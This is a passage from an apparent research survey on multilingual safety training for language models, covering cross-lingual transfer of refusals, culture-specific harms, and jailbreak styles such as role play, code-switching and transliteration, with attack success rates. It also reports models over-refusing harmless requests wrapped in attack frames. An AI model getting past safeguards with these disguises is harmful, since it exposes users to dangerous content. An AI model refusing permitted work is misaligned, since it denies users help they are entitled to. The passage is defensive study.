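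Reward-based training undid part of the gain. Shen and colleagues traced this to the reward model, which picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. The second figure is about chance, so the reward model's scores in those languages give almost no useful guidance for training. DPO has no separate reward model, but it can have a similar problem if the language model itself can't distinguish the better answer from the worse in a given language.

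Most answers in these experiments were irrelevant, which makes the results harder to compare with later ones. Before training, 33.0% of answers in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource languages addressed the request. SFT raised these shares to 37.8% and 28.2%. Multiplying them by the harmful rates gives a rough ASR over all requests. In low-resource languages, this ASR was about 20% both before and after SFT, because the rise in relevant answers offset the somewhat lower harmful rate.

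Shen and colleagues also trained on one language at a time. SFT on a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and SFT on a low-resource language helped in neither group. This conflicts with RefusEU's 8B results, where even training on Latvian had a wide effect. One likely reason is that Llama 2 handled most of these languages poorly. The low-resource languages in RefusEU are also all official EU languages, while those in Shen and colleagues' study include Kamba, which has far less text online than any of them. Finally, RefusEU's models had once learned to refuse, and Llama 2's base version had not.

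The researchers suspected that the cause was too little low-resource text in pretraining. They repeated SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. In both language groups, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than for Llama 2. More multilingual pretraining may have helped a little, but there was no sign that it helped low-resource languages in particular.

Transfer was much stronger for a different safety task, reducing toxic output. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models openings in 17 languages from RTP-LX, a test set designed to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%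 for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because training adjusted under 2% of their weights. In mGPT, the smallest reductions were in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

Li and colleagues contrast this with the weak transfer that earlier studies found for refusing harmful requests. Avoiding toxic text may transfer more easily because the model only has to steer away from certain content, whereas to refuse a request it must recognise what the user is asking for. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their 8B models on RTP-LX. English-only training did better there too, lowering the average from 18.12% to 0.99%, compared with 2.23% for balanced training.

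### Translating the questions, the reasoning or both

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer who translates safety data for them must also decide whether to translate those steps or leave them in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026) compares these options in a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety.

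The experiment used STAR-1, an English safety set of about 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about safety policies before it answers. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that other developers had trained to reason in the user's language. GPT-4o mini translated the data. Al Sahili tested in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The scores are the average share of safe answers.

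| Training data | StrongREJECT (safe share) | JailbreakBench (safe share) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English questions and reasoning | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated questions, English reasoning | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| Translated questions and reasoning | 0.826 | 0.842 |

Translating the questions raised scores much more than translating the reasoning, although Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of the latter. On StrongREJECT, translating the questions raised the score by 0.145 over English data, and translating the reasoning added another 0.021. On JailbreakBench, the gains were 0.078 and 0.010. The smaller gains could easily be chance in a single run. The larger ones may partly come from having more training data, as in RefusEU, because translations were added to the same examples.

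Training on translated reasoning also often improved safety in English more than English-only training did. Al Sahili suggests that training on the same safety logic in several languages keeps the model from tying it to English wording. Longer training could have the same effect. Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern, particularly on JailbreakBench, possibly because of translation errors.

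This study is small. It used one 1.5B-parameter model and five languages, and no person checked the automated judge's verdicts. The evidence that translated reasoning makes the model safer is therefore weak, though translated refusals are still useful to speakers of those languages.

An experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, is another reason for caution. They gave a model the reasoning it had produced for an English question from MultiJail as it answered the same question in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali or Bengali. If poor reasoning caused the unsafe answers, the English reasoning should have made them safer. But the average attack success rate hardly changed, going from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma 4 12B. In Nepali, where Qwen3-8B was weakest, its rate rose slightly, from 27.62% to 27.94%.

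Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning without further training, and their models often reason in English whatever the language of the question, so their result does not rule out a benefit from training on translated reasoning. But it suggests that good reasoning is not enough if the model fails to act on it when answering in Nepali. Al Sahili's label for the last setting, "translated questions and answers", suggests that the final answers were translated along with the reasoning, so the small extra gain could come from either. Training on translated final answers with the reasoning left in English would help separate the two effects.

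## Harms specific to a culture

Most of the tests described so far use requests that would be harmful anywhere, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Aakanksha and colleagues call these global harms. A reader can recognise a local harm only with some knowledge of a culture or its history. Their guidelines for prompt writers give the example of a mother who asks how to make sure her "little monkey" grows up healthy. "Monkey" is an endearment in some languages, but it is very offensive in Persian.

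Local knowledge also matters when refusing would be the wrong response. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tests models on harms from ten countries. Models should refuse its malicious requests, such as one for help with fraud involving *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit in Korea's rental system. Other requests come from well-meaning users who need a warning that they are about to give offence, for example by sending chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death.

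Translating an English question set would not produce either request, so someone has to adapt the questions or write new ones. Models make many mistakes at this. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, found errors in 71% of Bengali and 36% of Malay questions after plain translation by a language model. They then had a model check each translation for local references and preserved intent, and repair the faulty ones. This cut the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

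### Training on global or local harms

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues tested whether local harms need their own training data. They paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers also marked each harm as universal or local, meaning specific to some cultures. In the resulting Aya red-teaming dataset, 34% of the 7,419 prompts are marked local. The share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

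The team considered this too little data for training. It drew 100 seed questions per language, half global and half local, and had Command R+, a Cohere model, rephrase them. Command R+ and a larger version of Aya 23 each answered the rephrased questions, and GPT-4 picked the answer it preferred. This produced 5,457 preference pairs, fewer than ten per seed. GPT-4's preference does not guarantee that the chosen answer is safe or that the rejected one is harmful.

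The experiments covered six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. Safety pairs made up about 15% of the main training mixture, and the rest was general preference data. The team trained versions of Aya 23 8B whose safety examples were all global, all local, or a mix of the two, and tested them on the native speakers' own prompts. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. The first row is calculated from the published reductions.

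| Training | Safety examples | Global harms (harmful answers, %) | Local harms (harmful answers, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 | 26 |
| SFT | Global only | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| SFT | Local only | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| SFT | Both | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | Global only | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | Local only | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | Both | 12.9 | 10.6 |

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), training only on local harms cut harmful answers by 77.8% on global prompts and 71.1% on local ones. Training only on global harms cut them by 66.2% and 59.3%. The local examples thus worked better even on global prompts. Because each kind of training also reduced the other kind of harm, Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that learning is shared between the two.

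The advantage of local examples is harder to explain. After SFT alone it is small, at 1.7 points on global prompts and 0.5 on local ones. Most of it appears during DPO, which helped the local-only model considerably but changed the results of the other two by less than a point. The model trained on both kinds did no better than the global-only model. If local examples caused the advantage, the model trained on both should have shown some of it. A single unusually good DPO run could produce the same pattern.

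The content of the prompts may also matter. Most of the local prompts printed in the paper are about insulting, excluding or threatening a group of people. Three of the dataset's nine harm categories concern prejudice of this kind, so the global test probably contains many similar requests.

Some prompts with the local label also require little local knowledge. One asks in Hindi how to threaten Dalits into leaving school, and a model can recognise the threat without knowing anything about caste. The team also told its writers that many submissions were labelled wrongly, so the labels are unreliable. For both reasons, transfer may look easier in this experiment than it would be for harms like the Persian insult.

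The scores also depend on GPT-4's judgments, and it missed more than half of the harmful answers in a sample that native speakers checked. If GPT-4 misses local harms more often than global ones, that could partly explain why the untrained model seems safer on local prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues mention poor calibration on local examples as a possible reason why training on both kinds reduced local harms slightly less than global ones. They also suggest that the training data contained more global harms, or that global harms transfer better between languages. In French, harmful answers to local prompts increased, even though harmful answers fell by 32.1% overall.

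### IndoSafety's questions and answers

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) presents safety data built for Indonesia, including many questions that depend on local knowledge. It takes five general areas of risk from earlier research and adds a sixth for Indonesia, which covers ethnic customs, religion, disputed history, separatism, claims about the supernatural, false or sensitive information about Indonesian people and institutions, and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy. The expected answer is not always a refusal. When a user asks about a disputed historical event, for example, a safe answer explains that several interpretations exist and that none is official.

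The team wrote 321 Indonesia-specific questions by hand and used them as examples for an open model, QwQ-32B, which wrote more. It had considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but those models' safety filters blocked the task. After manual checks, the dataset had 1,042 Indonesia-specific questions. The rest came from English sets, which the team machine-translated and then edited by hand, for instance replacing the name DeShawn with Slamet and pounds with kilograms.

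Of the 2,514 questions, 500 became the test set. Native speakers corrected machine-made versions of these in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The other 2,014 questions became the training set, with safe answers written by GPT-4o in formal Indonesian only. Just under half of the training questions concern the Indonesia-specific risks.

Azmi and colleagues used this set to fine-tune Sailor2 8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages. It had given the most unsafe answers of the ten models they tested. Sailor2 does not support Minangkabau, so they left that language out of the comparison. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. Each language variety has 377 general and 123 Indonesia-specific questions.

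| Language variety | General questions, before and after (unsafe answers, %) | Indonesia-specific questions, before and after (unsafe answers, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 38 → 6 | 46 → 9 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 29 → 6 | 43 → 4 |
| Javanese | 36 → 8 | 49 → 12 |
| Sundanese | 33 → 8 | 44 → 12 |

Training in formal Indonesian carried over well to Javanese and Sundanese, although unsafe answers remained somewhat more common in those two languages. Unsafe answers to the Indonesia-specific questions fell about as steeply as those to the general ones. Training helped least with misinformation, where unsafe answers in formal Indonesian fell from 33 to 15 of 54. Learning to decline may help less in this category because the model also has to know which claims are false.

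These results show that about 2,000 examples can make a model much safer on local questions. The team did not train another version on the general questions alone, so it is unclear whether the examples had to be local. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Accuracy on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point. The team did not test for over-refusal, which is a particular concern here because a model that declines every question about religion or history would be of little use in Indonesia.

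### Local names in MSafeTemp

MSafeTemp allows a closer comparison, because its translated and localized prompts come from the same templates. The local names come from the cultural card for each language, which also notes the roles each name can play in a prompt. A judge model accepts a name only if it suits the slot, makes historical sense and doesn't turn victims into perpetrators. Neuwinger and colleagues reviewed the cards by hand only in a few languages they knew, and another model, Gemini Flash 3.6, checked every card.

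The next table compares the attack success rate (ASR) for the two kinds of prompt, averaged over the languages that have both.

| Model | HarmBench, translated → localized (ASR, %) | WildGuardMix, translated → localized (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 → 2.6 | 3.2 → 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2 → 2.6 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
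| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 → 12.1 | 10.7 → 10.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1 → 5.9 | 14.2 → 9.3 |

Localization lowered ASR statistically significantly for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six on WildGuardMix. Apertus-8B became less safe on HarmBench but safer on WildGuardMix, so the effect depends on the questions as well as the model. The instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B, a smaller model not in this table, had the clearest increase in ASR, from 21.9% to 27.3% on HarmBench.

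Gemma could reword each request around the local name, so these comparisons change more than the names. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore ran another test in 12 languages with the wording fixed. Changing only the names made little difference to how often the models failed. Apertus-8B had an ASR of 11.2% with generic fills and 13.1% with local names, while Olmo-3.1-32B had 14.0% and 13.3%.

Local names did affect which requests drew a harmful answer. Of every 100 requests that drew one in either the translated version or the version with local names, only 40 to 45 did so in both. About 25 to 27 did so only with local names, so a developer who tested only translated prompts would have missed them.

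Some of these failures may have little to do with culture, because any new set of fills can expose new weaknesses. In another analysis, Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing only one fill per template missed about half of the templates that could draw a harmful answer, so two batches of generic fills would also give somewhat different results. Measuring that difference would show how much of the 45% is due to local names.

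Training on MSafeTemp made both localized and translated prompts much less effective. After SFT and DPO, the instruction-tuned Apertus-8B had an attack success rate of 0.1% on localized HarmBench prompts and 1.2% on translated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.9% and 1.9%. But MSafeTemp's training portion also contains localized prompts, so these results do not show that training on translated prompts alone would have been enough.

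### A general notion of harm or local knowledge

These results may mean that models learn a general notion of harm and apply it to unfamiliar people and places. The Aya results and the fixed-wording test in MSafeTemp fit this reading, and Lee and colleagues' tests on national security and public safety also support it. Native Korean speakers replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones while keeping the harmful intent the same. When the prompts were in English, the Korean setting reduced harmful content for all 14 models. On average, changing the setting lowered the harm score by about 4 points, while changing the language lowered it by about 10. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also suggests that language matters more than localization. It reports that models represent translated and localized prompts in the same language similarly, but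 that both are only weakly connected to the models' representations of harm in English.

However, MSafeTemp and the Korean study both put new names into prompts about kinds of harm that models have already learned from English. Lee and colleagues discuss two other Korean test sets, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, which showed the opposite effect: models gave more harmful answers to prompts adapted to Korea. They point out that KSAFE-MM contains new questions about sensitive Korean history and society. It also uses images, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that recognises a familiar crime under a new name may not recognise a harm that has no English equivalent.

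The other reading is that training must teach local knowledge, or at least teach models to use the knowledge they already have. The best evidence for this comes from Choi and colleagues, who collected 1,000 everyday requests, 100 per country, each with a possible offence hidden among the details. In one, a user in Türkiye mentions planning to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. Ten leading models from 2025 and early 2026 detected the problem in 49.9% of these requests on average. They detected it 83.2% of the time when the request was short and mainly about the sensitive act. In many cases, the models evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while doing another task.

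Models that resisted harmful requests better did not reliably detect more of these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most, at 76.1%, yet 43.4% of the country-specific attacks on it succeeded. Only 30.6% of attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded, but it detected just 25.4% of the hidden problems. Across the seven closed models, the correlation between attack success rate and detection rate was −0.27, which is not statistically significant, though seven models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Training on text in the local language does not seem to be enough either, since most of the 27 models built for particular countries detected fewer than 15% of the problems.

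The two readings probably apply to different harms. General safety training seems to work when the wording of a request makes its purpose clear, whatever names the request contains. It is less likely to help when the words look harmless and only someone with local knowledge would recognize the problem. For those cases, developers need questions from people who know the culture, and answers that explain the problem instead of only refusing. IndoSafety comes closest to providing such data.

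## How far the training reaches unfamiliar attack styles

A model that declines a plain request may still fulfil the same request in disguise. Published attack styles fall into a few broad families:

- Role play puts the request inside a story, or asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules.
- Reformatting presents the request as something else, such as computer code or a technical report.
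- A change of tense turns a request for help into a question about the past.
- Added instructions limit the words the model may use, or distract it with another task.
- Mixing combines two languages in one request, or writes a language in letters it does not normally use.

Many attack styles put the request inside a fixed text, or frame, which makes it easy to overestimate what a model has learned. If a model sees a 200-word frame around ten-word requests in hundreds of training examples, always followed by a refusal, it can learn to refuse whenever it recognises the frame. It would then do perfectly on new requests in that frame without having learned to find the request inside, and a new frame could work as well as the old one did before training. A fair test therefore has to keep whole styles out of training, not just individual requests.

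### Egida's test on new styles and topics

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built this kind of test into Egida. The training portion has 11 attack styles and six topic groups: violent crime, cybercrime, sexual crimes and erotic content, hate and harassment, misinformation, and dangerous acts including self-harm. The test portion has nine other styles and three other topic groups: health, illegal weapons and substances, and non-violent crimes such as fraud.

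The team chose the test styles partly for their difficulty. Two of them, a well-known role-play style and a teaching scenario, had drawn the most harmful answers from the original models. The other seven are variants of one published method, so they dominate any average over the nine. The test styles are also not fully separate from the training styles, because the teaching scenario comes from the same attack research as two of the styles used in training.

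The experiment used Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. Their developers had already trained all four on preferences, so training on Egida added a round of direct preference optimization (DPO) to their existing safety training.

On the unseen styles and topics, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. Most of the gain came within the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The paper's abstract gives an ASR of around 5% for the most successful style after training but doesn't name the model. Renting the computing for the largest runs would have cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

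Before this training, the larger models were safer than the smaller ones. Afterwards, model family mattered more than size. With only 1,000 pairs, the small Llama became safer than the large Qwen. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' technical reports and found none. Both families had been trained on similar amounts of text and had already undergone DPO.

These results are good evidence that the models learned more than a set of frames, since none of the test frames was in the training data. But they do not show how much protection a model loses when a style is new, because no safety test used familiar styles for comparison. The topics also changed along with the styles, so their effects cannot be separated.

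Part of the improvement could also come from models refusing more readily in general, since Llama-3.1-70B was both the safest of the four models and the most prone to over-refusal. Egida contains no harmless questions in attack frames, so training on it does nothing to stop a model from refusing any request with an unusual framing.

### Volume or variety

Developers with limited time need to know whether to collect more examples or more kinds of example. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 4 or 6 topic groups and on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles (the twelfth is probably the plain question). More variety lowered ASR in some runs, but not significantly, and adding more pairs had a stronger effect. The team cites the 2024 HarmBench paper for the opposite view.

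Variety could matter because a model trained on a single attack style can easily memorise it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues themselves warn that models can resist the attacks they were trained on yet fail on slight variations. The case for volume is that a model has much the same task whatever the style, since it must find the underlying request and judge it. Egida may encourage this by pairing every version of a question with the same safe answer, so a few styles might be enough to teach the model to do this with unfamiliar ones.

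Egida has too few underlying questions to show whether 5,000 pairs in one attack style protect as well as 5,000 spread over twelve. The pairs from each target model average only about 180 to 530 per style. If the variety runs drew on these pairs, a run with one style would usually have had only a few hundred examples, well short of the 2,000 at which most of the gains had appeared. The comparison between one style and many therefore applies mainly to small training sets, in which each added pair still helps a lot.

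The team considers a variety of styles helpful but not essential. For a developer who has a few hundred pairs in several styles, collecting more of the target's failures is probably a better use of time than adding another style.

After training, ASR differed much more between attack styles than between topics. Some of this difference is expected, because the test has nine styles, chosen partly for difficulty, and only three topic groups. But the most effective style also changed from model to model, with no consistent pattern by family or size. The styles that work on one Llama model are therefore a poor guide to the weaknesses of a Qwen model, or even of another Llama model. This is another reason to take the rejected answers from the target model.

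### Attack frames in many languages

Egida's results are all for English, and results for plain requests in other languages are a poor guide to how models handle attack styles in those languages. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages and found that the models were generally safer in high-resource languages when requests were plain, but could be more vulnerable in those languages when requests used an attack style.

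Neuwinger and colleagues included a much broader test in MSafeTemp. They took 300 localized HarmBench requests in each of 58 languages and put each into a frame from a translated collection based on a public toolkit for testing models. They did the same with 300 harmless requests in each of 60 languages. The table compares the results with those for requests without a frame.

| Model | Harmful, no frame (ASR, %) | Harmful, in a frame (ASR, %) | Harmless, no frame (declined, %) | Harmless, in a frame (declined, %) |
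|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | below 0.1 | 3.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 12.1 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 12.4 | 31.8 | 10.2 | 5.3 |

Apertus-v1.5-8B looks safe on translated requests (1.9% harmful answers) and localized ones (1.8%), but it gives harmful answers to almost a quarter of localized requests in a frame. It also declines far fewer harmless requests when they are in a frame. The frames seem to make this model less likely to refuse requests in general, whether or not they are harmful.

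Qwen3.5-27B reacts in the opposite way. It almost never gives a harmful answer, with or without an attack frame, but adding a frame raises the share of harmless requests it declines from 3.5% to 31.1%. The model evidently treats the frame itself as a warning sign. This matters little to ordinary users, few of whom would put a harmless question inside an attack frame. But some of the model's resistance may depend on recognising frames. The ones tested came from a public toolkit that Qwen's developers could have used in training, so a frame unlike any of them would be a harder test.

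Neuwinger and colleagues ran the same test on models that they had trained on MSafeTemp, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with DPO.

| Model | Harmful in a frame: before → SFT → DPO (ASR, %) | Harmless in a frame: before → SFT → DPO (declined, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 31.8 → 0.9 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 20.5 → 8.5 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 24.6 → 1.8 → 0.3 | 8.7 → 14.9 → 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 → 0.9 → 0.5 | 8.2 → 11.0 → 10.3 |
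| Olmo-3-7B | 22.3 → 1.5 → 1.0 | 10.0 → 35.9 → 21.3 |

Training removed nearly all the harmful answers. Three of the four models became only about two to three points more likely to decline harmless requests in attack frames, so they did not simply learn to refuse every request in an attack frame. This is probably because the SFT portion of the training data includes 22,446 harmless requests in attack frames, with helpful answers, alongside 56,258 harmful ones.

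Those examples also make this a weak test of unfamiliar styles, because the test frames may have been among the training frames. Only the requests were certain to be new, since they came from HarmBench and the training data came from WildGuardMix. Almost all the WildGuardMix seeds (2,490 of 2,500) are also adversarially worded themselves, so the training already covered a wide range of ways to disguise a request.

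The results are more informative about languages. Fifteen of the 58 languages had no safety training data. Apertus-v1.5-8B's average of 0.3% could hide a higher rate in those 15, but not a very high one. If every harmful answer had been in an unseen language, and the true average was just under 0.35%, the rate there would be

$$
\frac{0.35\% \times 58}{15} \approx 1.4\%.
$$

The same calculation gives a limit of about 4% for Olmo-3-7B. Protection against these frames therefore reached languages without safety data. The test omits Zulu, the trained Apertus-8B's weakest language on requests without a frame, because Zulu has no cultural card.

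### Repeated attempts and reworded frames

An average over single attempts understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. In a smaller experiment, Neuwinger and colleagues put each of 200 localized requests into ten frames and tested four models on the results before any training on MSafeTemp.

| Model | No frame (ASR, %) | In a frame, per attempt (ASR, %) | At least one success in ten (% of requests) |
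|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 8.0 | 26.1 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 19.2 | 60.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 19.6 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.0 |

For Olmo, the frames were no more effective on average than the request alone, but for more than half of the requests, at least one of ten frames drew a harmful answer. Much of that increase comes from making ten attempts instead of one, so the last column does not measure how effective the frames are.

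It does show how failures are distributed. If every attempt on Apertus-8B had the same independent chance of success, $p = 0.261$, about 95% of the requests would have succeeded at least once ($1 - (1-p)^{10}$). The actual figure was 64.8%, so some requests must fail in nearly every frame, while others succeed in several. More training examples in attack frames would help most if they focused on the second group, which a developer can find only by trying several frames on each request.

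Even rewording a familiar attack template can make it more effective. On MSafeTemp's held-out WildGuardMix seeds, all seven models compared gave harmful answers more often to paraphrased templates than to directly translated ones. The difference was under 0.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B but 1.9 points for Olmo-3.1-32B and 3.7 points for Apertus-70B, where the attack success rate rose from 11.7% to 15.4%.

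Paraphrasing did not have this effect on HarmBench. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that a HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly repeats, whereas paraphrasing a WildGuardMix prompt changes its disguise. This gives some support to the case for variety, since a model that had fully learned to look past a disguise would not be affected by its wording. But the models had not been trained on MSafeTemp, so the result does not show that adding paraphrases to the training data would remove the weakness.

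### Mixed languages and other scripts

Egida has no styles that mix languages or scripts, although these are an obvious risk for a multilingual model. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared four ways of changing the language of a request:

- translation of the whole request
- code-switching, which mixes English with another language
- transliteration, which writes the request in a different script according to its sound
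- translationese, which here means text that a machine has translated back and forth

They applied all four to 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public English set, in 18 languages, ranging from English, Spanish and Chinese to Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. They did no safety training, so their results show only where released models are weak.

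With ordinary translation, Llama's average attack success rate showed the familiar rise as data became scarcer, from about 8% in the languages with the most data to over 70% in the two groups with the least. Code-switching attacks had more even success rates across languages and still worked where data is scarcest. In Yoruba, they succeeded 62% of the time against Aya and 82% against Llama.

Transliteration was most effective in some languages that are otherwise well protected. Aya's ASR in Korean was 14% after ordinary translation and 98% after transliteration. Llama's ASR was 99% in transliterated Korean and 97% in transliterated Chinese. Translationese also raised ASR in several languages, for example from 15% to 48% for Llama in Hindi.

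If these figures are right, safety data written only in a language's standard script may leave a large gap when people type that language in Latin letters. Many Hindi and Arabic speakers do this in everyday messages, so the gap would also affect people who are not attacking the model. A developer could easily add transliterated questions to the training data.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that misreads a request in Zulu and writes fluently about something else counts as unsafe. They report attack success rates of 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu for Llama-3.1-8B. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model on translated HarmBench requests, counting only answers with harmful content, and found rates of 20.4% and 26.9%. The two studies used different questions, but the gap is so large that many of the successes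 in *Minionese* were probably irrelevant answers.

The same problem affects transliteration and translationese. A small model may not understand Chinese written in Latin letters, and repeated translation can change a harmful request into a harmless one, which the model would be right to answer. Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, but their filter mainly checks an answer's language, length and characters, not whether it addresses the request.

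Some of the transliteration results are also hard to explain. Qwen's ASR was 75% in Yoruba and 90% in Scottish Gaelic after ordinary translation, but 0% in both after conversion to Latin letters. Both languages already use Latin letters, so the conversion should have changed very little. The drop may be due to an error in the conversion or the scoring. It weakens the researchers' conclusion that a language's script determines how well transliteration works, even though they saw a similar pattern in all three models.

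Their broader finding, that the four methods affect languages differently, is more certain. Testing a model only on translated requests will therefore not show how it responds to the other three methods.

### New styles in new languages

Egida tests models on attack styles left out of their training, but it trains and tests only in English. RefusEU covers more languages, but its training and test questions share the same styles, many of which are everyday ways of writing rather than disguises. MSafeTemp tests languages that were absent from its safety data, but on models whose training had already included attack frames. Self-Defence worked less well under attack than on plain requests, and was tested against only one English attack instruction.

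None of these four designs clearly holds out both a set of languages and a set of attack styles, and separate results for each cannot fill the gap. Suppose that a trained model has an ASR of 3% for familiar styles in a language it was trained on. Suppose also that this rises to 9% if either the style or the language is new. For a new style in a new language, there are several plausible outcomes:

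- If the same requests cause the failures in both cases, the rate could stay near 9%.
- If each change adds six points, it would be 15%.
- If each change triples the rate, it would be 27%.

If the rate before training was 30%, the last outcome would mean almost no protection, even though both separate tests had looked reassuring.

A developer could measure this directly by translating Egida's 20 styles into several languages, leaving some styles and some languages out of training, and reporting results for all four combinations of trained or held-out style and language. Speakers of each language would need to check the translated frames, because some may become less effective in translation, as Lee and colleagues suspected for Korean. If a translated frame no longer works on the model before safety training, testing it afterwards cannot show whether the training helped.

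## Why safety carries over only in part

English safety training protects some languages much less than others, as the larger RefusEU model's failures in Slovenian and Slovak showed. Ifebi and colleagues describe how a model may fail in a language either because it does not recognise that a request is harmful or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. The answers look the same in either case, so researchers compare what happens inside the model.

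### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually take the list for the last token of a request, because by then the model has processed all of it. They average the lists for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other:

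$$
r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}
$$

The result, $r$, is called the refusal direction because adding more of it to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. Some researchers call it a harmfulness direction, because a request's position along it also indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful.

To compare two languages, researchers calculate a direction in each and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

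### Two findings that seem to conflict

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal directions are nearly parallel across 14 languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches almost the opposite conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful questions that native speakers corrected after machine translation, each paired with a localized version. The researchers measured how much of the English refusal direction remains in each language:

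$$
\text{share retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}
$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction, $r_{\ell}$ is the direction in the other language, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The main table covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at one middle layer. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and about 27% in the remaining one, Swahili in Llama. It was negative in half of the 12.

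The signal in another language can be weaker than in English or point in a different direction, and the right-hand side of the formula separates these two possible causes of the loss. Dividing the published shares by the cosines shows that the directions in the African languages are 28% to 60% as long as the English one. If they were also parallel to it, the model would retain that share of the signal, so most of the loss comes from the angle. In Qwen2.5, for example, the Twi direction is 60% as long as the English one, but the model retains only 8.6% of the signal because the cosine between the two directions is 0.14.

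Localization made little difference to the directions, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between those for literal and localized prompts. The researchers interpret this as closeness in meaning. The evidence is indirect, because the measure compares averages over many prompts and subtracts the same harmless average from both, which makes the results more alike.

Some of the loss may be due to poor general language ability rather than safety. The models often garbled Amharic or repeated the prompt, and they split Amharic words into many tokens, which can distort the activations. In one Swahili example, however, Mistral wrote a coherent, grammatical answer to a harmful request, so poor comprehension does not explain its failure to refuse.

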